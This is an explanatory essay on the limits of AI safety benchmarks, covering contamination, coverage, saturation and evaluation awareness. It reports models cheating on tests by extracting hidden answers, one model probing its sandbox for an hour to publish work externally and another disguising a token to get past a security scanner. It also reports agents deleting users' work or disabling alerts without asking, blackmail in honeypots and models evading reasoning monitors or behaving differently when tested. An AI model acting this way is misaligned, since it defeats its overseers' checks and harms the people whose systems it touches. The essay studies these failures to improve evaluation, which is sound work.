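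Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and the Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8k tended to drop further (a Spearman correlation of 0.6), which suggests that they had memorised some of it. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved over half of the new problems, and the leading models hardly dropped at all. Zhang and colleagues suspected that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen them. In this case contamination exaggerated the models' ability by a few points.

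Contamination did more damage to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024. In each task, a model reads a bug report from an open-source project and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark, one of which is that many tasks were faulty. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned.

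The other reason is that the models had seen some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning contained information about that parameter from the software's release notes. The two problems make each other worse, because when a test requires an unstated detail, having seen the original fix can help more than programming skill.

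To find out how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official solution, so a judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. This proves that the models had been exposed to those tasks, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from it.

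More recent evidence suggests that some models have been exposed to hidden tests as well. One task in the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The task's instructions give no vocal ranges, but the hidden tests check for them. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* had Kimi K3.1 Pro list the instructions, the model included all four ranges. A harmony textbook would give similar ranges, so this example alone proves little. But the model stated apparent hidden rules while solving nine of 63 tasks, compared with only one for its predecessor.

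A measurement can become almost meaningless if the model finds answers during the test. METR, an independent evaluation group, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

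| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved the same task without cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which were already scarce. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR had to rely on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

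Some public tests are not compromised. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, has a public and a private part. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two parts had a correlation of about 0.97, and there was no sign that public items inflated any model's result. The gaps were larger in *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools. Models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on its public half. OpenAI's models averaged 8.4 points higher and open-source models 3.8. *MCP-Atlas* treats these gaps as a reason to investigate rather than evidence of contamination, because it compared only a few models and the groups were uneven.

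### When the right answer is a refusal

A leaked mathematics problem often comes with its solution, but a leaked harmful request from a safety test need not come with a refusal, so training on it may not raise a model's safety score. If the request appears in a chat log where the chatbot complied, training on it could lower the score. Raising the score generally requires training the model to refuse that request or others like it, as the Chinese standard encourages providers to do. The main worry is therefore that the model learns to refuse requests that sound like the benchmark. It can give the same refusal to all 500 requests, so it doesn't need to memorise a different answer for each.

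It is easier to prepare a model for a repetitive benchmark. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that over 45% of the 520 items in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, were nearly identical to another item. They also reworded items from AdvBench and HarmBench without changing the intent, and ten models gave far more unsafe answers to the reworded items than to the originals. Safety training on requests written in the benchmarks' style could explain this, but the rewording might also draw unsafe answers from a model that had never seen anything like either benchmark. Golchin and Wetter had no unexposed models to compare, whereas Zhang and colleagues could rule out such a difference in difficulty by testing older, unexposed models.

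Studies with newly written items have the same weakness. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) replaced the prompts of a 2024 safety benchmark and tested 14 models on both sets. The average safety score in English fell by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V3.2 fell the most, by 0.20, while two models scored slightly higher on the new prompts. Two others had perfect scores on both sets, but on the new one this was only because a filter blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The new prompts were also meant to be more realistic and harder, and some added an appeal to authority, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from novelty.

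Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found larger gaps in a test of ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen for harmful requests. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones, while an IBM model lost only 6.5 points. Young suggests contamination as a possible cause. But only 145 prompts were new, and many of them presented a harmful request as business or research, which would make them harder for any classifier. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) also reports much higher scores on public safety benchmarks than on a private one, but those benchmarks differ in other ways too.

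The clearest evidence comes from an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers deliberately trained a model for a safety test. The test used honeypots, fictional scenarios that tempt a model to reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in them. Examples without explanations reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and adding more of these reduced it to about 1%.

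This training did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits. An evaluator who saw only the honeypot results would have thought the problem almost solved. The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which it advised users about their own ethical dilemmas. These conversations were much less like the test, but about 3 million tokens (word fragments) of them improved the honeypot score as much as 85 million tokens of honeypots did. The model also did better in the audits, so training for good behaviour can improve more than the score on one test.

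Kutasov and colleagues report that only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had any training on the honeypot-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the later Claude 4.6 models. These models also differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence. Those experiments are one company's tests of its own models, and they concern agents tempted to misbehave rather than chatbots that receive harmful requests.

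There is little direct evidence of preparation for ordinary refusal benchmarks. Nobody seems to have built a matching test for one as carefully as GSM1k was built, so there is no good estimate of how many points preparation adds to a typical safety score. *aiXamine* (2026) offers indirect evidence. Within its safety tests, a model's best and worst categories were 16.8 points apart on average. The study compares this gap to overfitting, where a system learns its training examples but not the general rule, though some categories may simply be harder. The Anthropic result shows that a developer can nearly eliminate a failure on a test while much of the wider problem remains.

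### Keeping the test out of reach

The obvious remedy is to keep the test items private. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, does this for the benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and publishes each model's results. The industry consortium MLCommons keeps half of the 24,000 prompts in its safety benchmark *AILuminate* (2025) confidential for the official test. The other half form a practice set, which developers can request, and MLCommons has published a tenth of it. Both sets were drawn at random from the same pool. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve to rotate into the official test and to check for overfitting.

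MLCommons draws both sets from one pool, which makes them close to a perfect twin test. If a model fails on 5% of prompts, chance would rarely separate its two scores by more than about 0.6 percentage points, so a larger gap would suggest that someone had trained on the practice prompts. But the sets also share a style, so a developer who trains on the practice set may improve both scores equally, leaving no gap.

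Keeping a test private has other limits. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the items there. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k, and although they thought developers were unlikely to train on the problems, they kept a few back in case. Angulo and colleagues add that privacy doesn't help when the source material is public. If the items are based on published medical cases, a model may already know the cases. Privacy also doesn't stop an agent from finding answers in the test environment. To guard against this, the evaluator needs to isolate the environment and read the records of each run. Even isolation can fail. In July 2026, models in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and into other organisations' systems.

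Automatically generated items are harder to leak, because the evaluator can replace them for every test. *AIR-BENCH Live* does this, and *SDEval* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) generates new versions of existing text-and-image safety items, which significantly affects the results. However, replacing items makes scores harder to compare. If a model scores lower on this year's items than its predecessor did on last year's, the evaluator can't tell whether the model or the items caused the drop without running both models on both sets. A developer can also learn the patterns in a generator's items, especially if the generator is public.

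The strongest objection to private tests is that outsiders can't check them. After dropping SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which seemed less contaminated. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the company later examined the public tasks, estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Engineers could find these faults because they could read the tasks. If a private safety benchmark had as many, the public couldn't find them because it would see only the scores.

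An outside evaluator does not entirely solve this problem. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication because METR had seen confidential information about the model. METR writes that this did not change its conclusions but also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A better compromise is to keep a test private while it is in use and publish it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three open-source models of different origins reached 95%. Outsiders can then look for bad items and rerun old models, though too late to influence the decisions that relied on the scores. In the meantime, a second evaluator could inspect the items in confidence. This seems preferable to a fully public test, because evaluators can correct a faulty item later but cannot remove a leaked one from a model that has trained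 on it. Secrecy helps much less against training on a test's style. To detect that, an evaluator needs a different kind of test, like the audits at Anthropic, and must keep the developer from training on that one too.

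## Which failures the test items leave out

Even a test that no developer has trained on cannot reveal a failure it has no items for. A test's coverage is the share of the relevant kinds of failure for which it has any items. Representativeness is a separate property. A test is representative if each kind of query makes up about the same share of the test as of real use.

The pharmacy chatbot gets the dose wrong whenever a parent gives a child's weight in stones. If one of a benchmark's 500 items is such a query, the benchmark covers the failure and will expose it. But the benchmark isn't representative, because only one in 200,000 real queries is of this kind, so the failure is 400 times as common in the test as in use. A representative sample of 500 real queries would have only about a one in 400 chance of including such a query. Someone looking for failures therefore wants coverage, while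 someone estimating how often customers meet them needs representative items or a way to correct for unrepresentative ones.

### Why a clean result may not carry over

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a short counterexample to the idea that a test with no failures must be evidence about how the system performs in use. Let *Q* be the distribution of queries in the test and *P* the distribution in use, and suppose the system fails on every query in some region *A* and nowhere else.

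- If *Q*(*A*) is close to 0, a test of any given size will almost certainly find no failures.
- If *P*(*A*) is close to 1, almost every query in use ends in a failure.

An AI system can pass a safety benchmark and still fail in cases the test items leave out. For example, a chatbot that misstates doses whenever a customer writes in Polish would pass any number of English test items, and a pharmacy chain in Kraków could then install it.

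To draw conclusions about real use from the test, the evaluator needs an assumption that links the two, for example that no query is more than ten times as common in use as in the test. Each term in the sum for the failure rate, and therefore the whole sum, is then at most ten times as large in use. If the rate in the test is below 0.1%, the rate in use is below 1%. No such limit exists in Kraków, because the test contains no Polish. The evaluator could instead assume that the model handles Polish as well as English, but that is a claim about the model and needs its own evidence.

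### What 210 safety benchmarks cover

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, is the review of 210 safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues cited. It sorts the benchmarks by what their designers knew about the risks.

| What the benchmark tests | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks, with preset triggers such as a fixed list of jailbreaks | 170 |
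| Known risks, with a search for new instances | 33 |
| Failures documented elsewhere in machine learning but seldom treated as safety problems | 5 |
| Failures that nobody had foreseen | 2 |

A typical benchmark in the third group tests how well a system performs on data unlike its training data. Of the two benchmarks in the last group, one used a language model to write the tests, and the other examined how several models interacted.

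The last number would be small in any review, since designers can hardly write items for failures they have never thought of. The 33 are more informative, because searching for new instances of a known risk is quite feasible, yet few benchmarks do it.

The scoring is also coarse. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or only on pass-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. On most of these tests, a crude insult and a workable plan for an attack would lower the score by the same amount.

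These counts are approximate. The researchers used English-language papers, mostly from large conferences, and stopped when further benchmarks showed no new patterns. They divided the papers among themselves and cross-checked each other's labels, and they describe the results as indicative trends. But an imbalance of 170 to 40 would remain even if many of the labels were wrong.

### Adjusting for how often people ask

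If a test covers a kind of harm but contains too much or too little of it, an evaluator can try to correct the score. Yu and colleagues propose

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence,

where the refusal rate comes from the benchmark and the prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the category. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. Its refusal rates come from the benchmark AIR-Bench 2024, and the prevalences come from the roughly one million real conversations in *WildChat* (2024). The old model serves only to show the method.

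Two of the four printed results do not follow from the formula. The table shows them beside the recomputed values, in harmful answers per 100,000 queries.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 1 | 1.1 |
| Hate | 0.951 | 0.14% | 7 | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.79% | 1,150 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 5.93% | 120 | 901 |

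For violence, (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, or 150 per 100,000, and for sexual content, (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 is about 0.009, or 900 per 100,000. The paper's appendix lists the same model with the two refusal rates swapped, which gives 120 per 100,000 for violence and 1,150 for sexual content. With either pairing, harmful answers about sex are several times as common as harmful answers about violence. The printed results show the reverse, probably because rows were mixed up.

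The illustration's main point still holds after the correction. All four refusal rates are between 0.8 and 0.98, but the expected number of harmful answers varies by a factor of hundreds.

The prevalence is the weakest input. *WildChat*'s chatbot was free and anonymous, which its creators thought might attract people with toxic requests, and many users probably came from the IT community. For ShareGPT, a set of conversations that users chose to share, the same paper reports that the filter flagged 0.08% of the material as sexual and 0.06% as violent. With those prevalences, both categories would fall between 9 and 16 per 100,000, and the large gap between them would disappear.

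The formula also assumes that the model refuses real queries as often as benchmark items in the same category. Many real queries classed as "violence" may be for a war novel or other fiction, which a model might rightly help with. The result is a frequency, so a bad answer to a suicidal user counts as much as an unwanted sex scene.

Yu and colleagues try to include severity in a second illustration, a small benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave answers below the standard for "good" 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimate that ChatGPT reaches 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%. After they adjusted for reach and for the severity of each scenario, the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models with the same failure rate may therefore differ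 greatly in potential harm. This is a rough estimate of exposure, not a count of injured teenagers, and the judge model agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled items.

### Tests that are meant to be unusual

Kaur measured how far the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench are from ordinary use by comparing them with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity was based on shared words, with more weight given to unusual ones, and the other used a neural network to compare meanings. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 by the first measure and 0.19 by the second, but their similarity to the real queries was only 0.057 and 0.055.

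The benchmarks do not resemble ordinary traffic, as expected. Questions about any one topic, such as baking, would probably resemble each other more than they resemble everything else people ask. Designers of adversarial tests can reply that they never meant them to resemble ordinary use. They want to know what happens when someone tries to misuse the model, and most of a random sample would not show them that.

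This is a good reason to include many hostile requests. However, the test then has to resemble real attacks, and Kaur's comparison provides no evidence on whether it does. AdvBench could differ greatly from ordinary queries and still resemble what attackers write. To find out, researchers would need a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. She thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

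The limited evidence available suggests that a benchmark may leave out the jailbreak prompts people use. Many of the jailbreak prompts in *WildChat* were exact copies of ones circulating on social media, and the most successful of seven popular prompts got a response that a filter flagged as toxic 71% of the time. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, an entry in a database of benchmark results, the original HarmBench evaluation applies 16 attack methods to each harmful request, but *HELM Safety* sends the requests without them. A good score on that version shows that the model refuses direct requests, but a determined attacker would soon try other methods.

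Harm can also occur without an attacker. The users whom GPT-4o flattered in April 2025 were mostly having ordinary conversations, which a test made of hostile requests does not cover.

A developer can use one test to see how a model handles difficult conversations and another to estimate how often it fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores on a set of difficult conversations and warns that the error rates are not representative of average traffic. By replaying real conversations with the new model, OpenAI separately estimates that about 8.6 in 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy and about 70 in 100,000 would violate its policy on sexual content.

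### Beyond one question and one answer

Most benchmarks also test only isolated exchanges, with one user message and one response (68% of those in the review by Yu and colleagues). People now use models in long conversations and with tools that can send money or change records. A refusal score from single exchanges applies to these uses only if the model is equally cautious in them.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested this for models that use tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets of three. The first version of each request was an ordinary chat message, the second gave the model tools, such as one for changing a student's grade, and the third added pressure from the user. The researchers wrote 20 rules for forbidden actions, such as making a change without the required approval, and used a program to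 check each tool call against them instead of asking a judge model whether the action was harmful.

One study of five open models looked only at harmful requests that a model had refused in chat. With tools and no pressure from the user, each model still made unsafe tool calls for between 10% and 52% of these requests. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B had one of the best refusal rates in chat (75%) but the worst result with tools. Cohere's Command R 7B had the lowest figure, but mainly because it seldom used its tools. It called one for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

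Adding safety reminders to the standing instructions helped some models a great deal. The failure rate of Google's Gemma 3 27B fell from 25% under neutral instructions to 3%, while Qwen3-14B's fell from 63% but was still 39%. A pharmacy or a bank would therefore need to test the exact set-up it plans to use.

The prompts with tools also mentioned the tools by name, so some of the gap may come from the change in wording. The models are fairly small and far behind the current leaders. But *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that Cartagena and Teixeira found the same divergence in frontier models, and reproduces it in open ones. It warns that a written refusal does not guarantee that the model withheld the tool call. An evaluator who reads only the text could therefore record a refusal for a request that the model was carrying out.

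Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models, examining a direction in their internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusal. In four of the five models, activity along this direction was weaker when tools were present, and in all five, weaker activity predicted unsafe calls fairly well. Restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model then made no call. Whatever makes these models refuse in conversation seems to control only part of what they do with tools.

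Models can also fail more often in long conversations. VentureBeat reported a test of GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo, a company that sells such tests, in which the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% over many turns. An attacker with many turns gets more attempts as well as a longer conversation, so the figures do not show that length alone makes a model easier to jailbreak. The distinction hardly matters to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot, because real users get many turns too.

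*Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) studied real conversations with companion chatbots that users had posted online. When users turned to sexual or violent language, the chatbots played along roughly 60% to 70% of the time and refused less than 10% of the time. People are more likely to post striking conversations, so these rates may not hold for companion chatbots in general, and some of the sexual content was presumably welcome. But a test item that makes a single harmful request in a fresh chat has little in common with a role-play that turns violent after an hour.

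Developers have started to test for failures that occur over the course of a conversation. The GPT-5.6 card includes tests on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance in which a simulated user reacts to what the model writes. The evaluator checks every response rather than only the last, because a model may give dangerous advice in the middle of a conversation and end it politely. Anthropic reports results for single requests and long conversations separately.

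Languages other than English remain a large gap. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examined 60 widely used text benchmarks, 44 of which are only in English. Most of these test capability, but Anthropic's test of harmful requests for Claude Opus 4.1 was also in English. Users in *WildChat* often switched languages, sometimes within a single message. A benchmark that only translates its English items would miss these mixed-language messages.

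### A model that did not give up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (summer 2026) describes a case in which the company's tests had no items for what went wrong. It involved an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods, the same one that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Soon after staff began using the model under monitoring, they saw behaviour that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access.

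In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal message service, but the contest's rules said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules. It was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access, so it spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published its work. Earlier models in the same position had given up on that part of the task.

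In another incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. When a security scanner blocked it for using a login token, the model disguised the token. It said openly, in its reasoning and to the user, that it did this to get round the scanner.

The sandbox had seemed adequate because the models inside it stopped trying. A test can therefore lose coverage even if its items don't change. When a new model can do something its predecessors could not, such as keep working on a task for an hour, it can fail in ways that were not worth testing before. OpenAI adds that each step in a long task may look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not, as with the agent that deleted the only backup.

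OpenAI turned the incidents into new evaluations, trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it. When the company replayed a small number of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it rated everything they missed as low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the first weeks. OpenAI gives no count of incidents or hours of use, so outsiders cannot tell how common the failures were, but its account does show that the company's tests had missed them.

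GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that same month, shows a similar contrast on a smaller scale. On the difficult conversations about prohibited content, it and its sister models did about as well as earlier models, except on gore. But in simulated coding work within OpenAI, it more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one real case, it could not find three virtual machines that a user had authorised it to delete, so it deleted work on three others without asking. OpenAI says such behaviour is still rare, but someone who saw only the content scores would not know that it had become more common.

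### When every model passes

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best models from each other and their scores are close to the highest that anyone has achieved. They measure this by comparing the best model's score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best model's, *s*₅:

saturation index = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

and SE is the standard error of the difference. An index near 1 means that the gap between the models is small compared with the noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

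That count depends heavily on how one estimates the noise. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the analysis. Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, the best model scores 98% and the fifth-best scores 96%. Their method treats it as having 20 items, which gives a saturation index of 0.87, or high. With all 400 items, the index is 0.06, or low. When the researchers used the full number of items, the order of the 60 benchmarks stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. The claim that some benchmarks are more saturated than others is therefore safer than the claim that half of them are saturated.

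Keeping the items private made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Larger tests were less saturated, as one would expect, since more items make small differences easier to detect.

The Stanford AIMS database marks several well-known safety benchmarks as saturated: HarmBench, AIR-Bench 2024, SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team.

Saturation can be a good sign, because if every leading model passes a valid benchmark, the models may have learned to do what it tests. SimpleSafetyTests remains useful as a regression check, since a developer would want any new model to refuse every request in it, but a pass doesn't show how a model handles harms that those requests don't cover.

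Developers have responded with harder tests. OpenAI introduced its difficult conversations because its standard evaluations had become "relatively saturated", and Anthropic added experimental, harder sets of harmful and benign requests to its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI built its set around cases that its existing models handled badly, which leaves room for scores to improve. But selecting the hardest cases makes a test less representative, and it adds little coverage of failures that existing models have never shown. For example, a test built from earlier models' mistakes would not have included an hour-long search for a way out of the sandbox, because those models gave up.

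## Whether a model behaves in a test as it does in use

A test can mislead even when it contains exactly the right situation, because the model may handle that situation differently in real work. Sometimes the reason is simply that the test task differs from the real one. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* describes a hypothetical developer who tests a model by having it design a company's security systems, then uses it for a different kind of cybersecurity work. The test result may not carry over to that work, even if the model takes the test for a real job. The other possible reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it.

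### Suspecting a test and acting on it

People use "evaluation awareness" for three separate claims: that a model suspects it is being tested, that it guesses what the test is for, and that it acts on that guess. Suppose someone asks an agent to free disk space on a server, and it finds a folder marked "do not delete". The file names look made up, and the agent writes in its reasoning that this may be a test. It might then guess that the test checks whether it heeds warnings, or whether it gets the job done. It might act on the guess, for example by keeping a folder that it would have deleted on a real server. But an agent can also suspect a test and carry on as usual, or guess the purpose wrongly and do worse.

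Researchers can measure whether a model suspects it is being tested by asking it or by reading its reasoning. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did both with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They gave the record of each conversation or task to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also used two monitors, which are models that read the reasoning. One looked for statements that someone was testing the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The other looked for "metagaming", OpenAI's term for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or supervise the work, beyond what the task itself mentions.

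| Source of the records | Classed as a test when asked | Awareness stated in reasoning | Metagaming in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing a hidden aim) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (satisfying the grader without doing the task) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

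The first column shows only that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked. It relied largely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions, and it misjudged some real conversations in which users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The next column counts only the suspicions that GPT-5.2 wrote down. The true share of scheming tests in which it suspected something is presumably between 26.8% and 99.99%.

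Researchers again read a model's reasoning to find out what it thinks a test is for. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes how a model might correctly recognise an alignment test about dangerous instructions, yet wrongly conclude that the test rewards following them. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* measured the effect of such guesses on Qwen3-32B, an open model. When the model's reasoning described a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when its reasoning described the request as a test of its boundaries. If an evaluator groups both kinds of guess together, their effects could easily cancel out.

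It takes an experiment to show that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, because a scenario that looks artificial may also be more tempting to misbehave in. Researchers therefore keep the task the same and change what the model believes about it, by adding a sentence to the prompt or altering the model's internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when this awareness was removed and decreased when it was added. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming.

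### Suspicions that models don't state

Apollo also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to the news site Forkast, the model stated that it was in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the drop does not show that the newer model was worse at spotting tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the model's system card cautions against taking the drop as good news.

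There is some evidence that models can recognise a test without stating it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness of being tested in most of the open models it surveyed, and searched their internal activity for unstated awareness. *where we are on evaluation awareness* cites Anthropic's Mythos, which behaved as if it had recognised a test although its written reasoning showed no sign of this.

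OpenAI's study of metagaming examined a part of o3's training that was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no alignment scenarios. During this training, the model's stated awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests. The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever or whatever might be checking its work. This makes metagaming hard to count, because a program that searched for the word "test" would have missed these passages, and people had to read a great deal of the model's reasoning to notice the change in wording.

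In one of the scenarios, the model records measurements that exceed a permitted limit and has a reason to falsify them. Between the end of that capability training and the release of o3, metagaming in this scenario fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. Training directly against such reasoning could make the problem worse by teaching the model to avoid detection.

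METR had the same worry about GPT-5.6 Sol's successors. If they showed far fewer faults, METR could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to evade the monitors. GPT-5.6 Sol itself misbehaved fairly openly, which gave METR some comfort because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse.

Anthropic tries to address this problem by examining the model's internal activity, as cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In an automated audit, another AI system probes the model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each record of the audit, and a judge scores the record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a specific choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of records, compared with 32% to 36% for the three earlier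 models that cheema lists. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made. Without that information, readers can't tell which way to adjust the audit's results.

### Six models that did worse in the test

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they compared did worse in OpenAI's evaluations than in real use. The evaluations covered long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. Hsu and Arnesen compared each model's success rate on these tasks with its success rate in real use, on decisions that tested a comparable distinction. The result is the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognised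 a safety test.

The gaps were largest for the models that most often misstated the evaluation's purpose. To test whether beliefs about the purpose affect behaviour, Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and telling them an incorrect one lowered it.

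According to SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a commentary on the study, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test checked whether it respected warnings, but only 18% when told that the same test checked whether it resisted prompt injection. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. A model trying to resist such an attack might mistake a genuine warning for a planted instruction and ignore it, which would explain the low figure.

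This is good evidence that a model's idea of the objective can change its score a lot, but weaker evidence that wrong guesses about the objective caused the gap between tests and real use. Telling a model that a test checks respect for warnings comes close to telling it to respect them, so part of the effect may come from the model following an instruction. The decisions in the evaluations may also have been harder than the ones in real use, even if they were carefully matched. Hsu and Arnesen say only that awareness of the objective "may explain" the gap.

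A model can also misinterpret people's intentions outside tests. SEIKOURI describes an OpenAI agent that disabled security alerts during internal use because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as applying to those alerts.

There is no reason to expect safety tests always to make models look worse than they are, since the direction of the error seems to depend on how each model interprets each test. A developer therefore can't assume that the scores are cautious estimates. According to SEIKOURI, OpenAI said in December 2026 that every new generation of its models shows more evaluation awareness, so a set-up that seemed real to one generation may look staged to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra fits this pattern. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays from the model's system card that it showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at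 evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between how models behave in tests and in use.

### A model that looked safer

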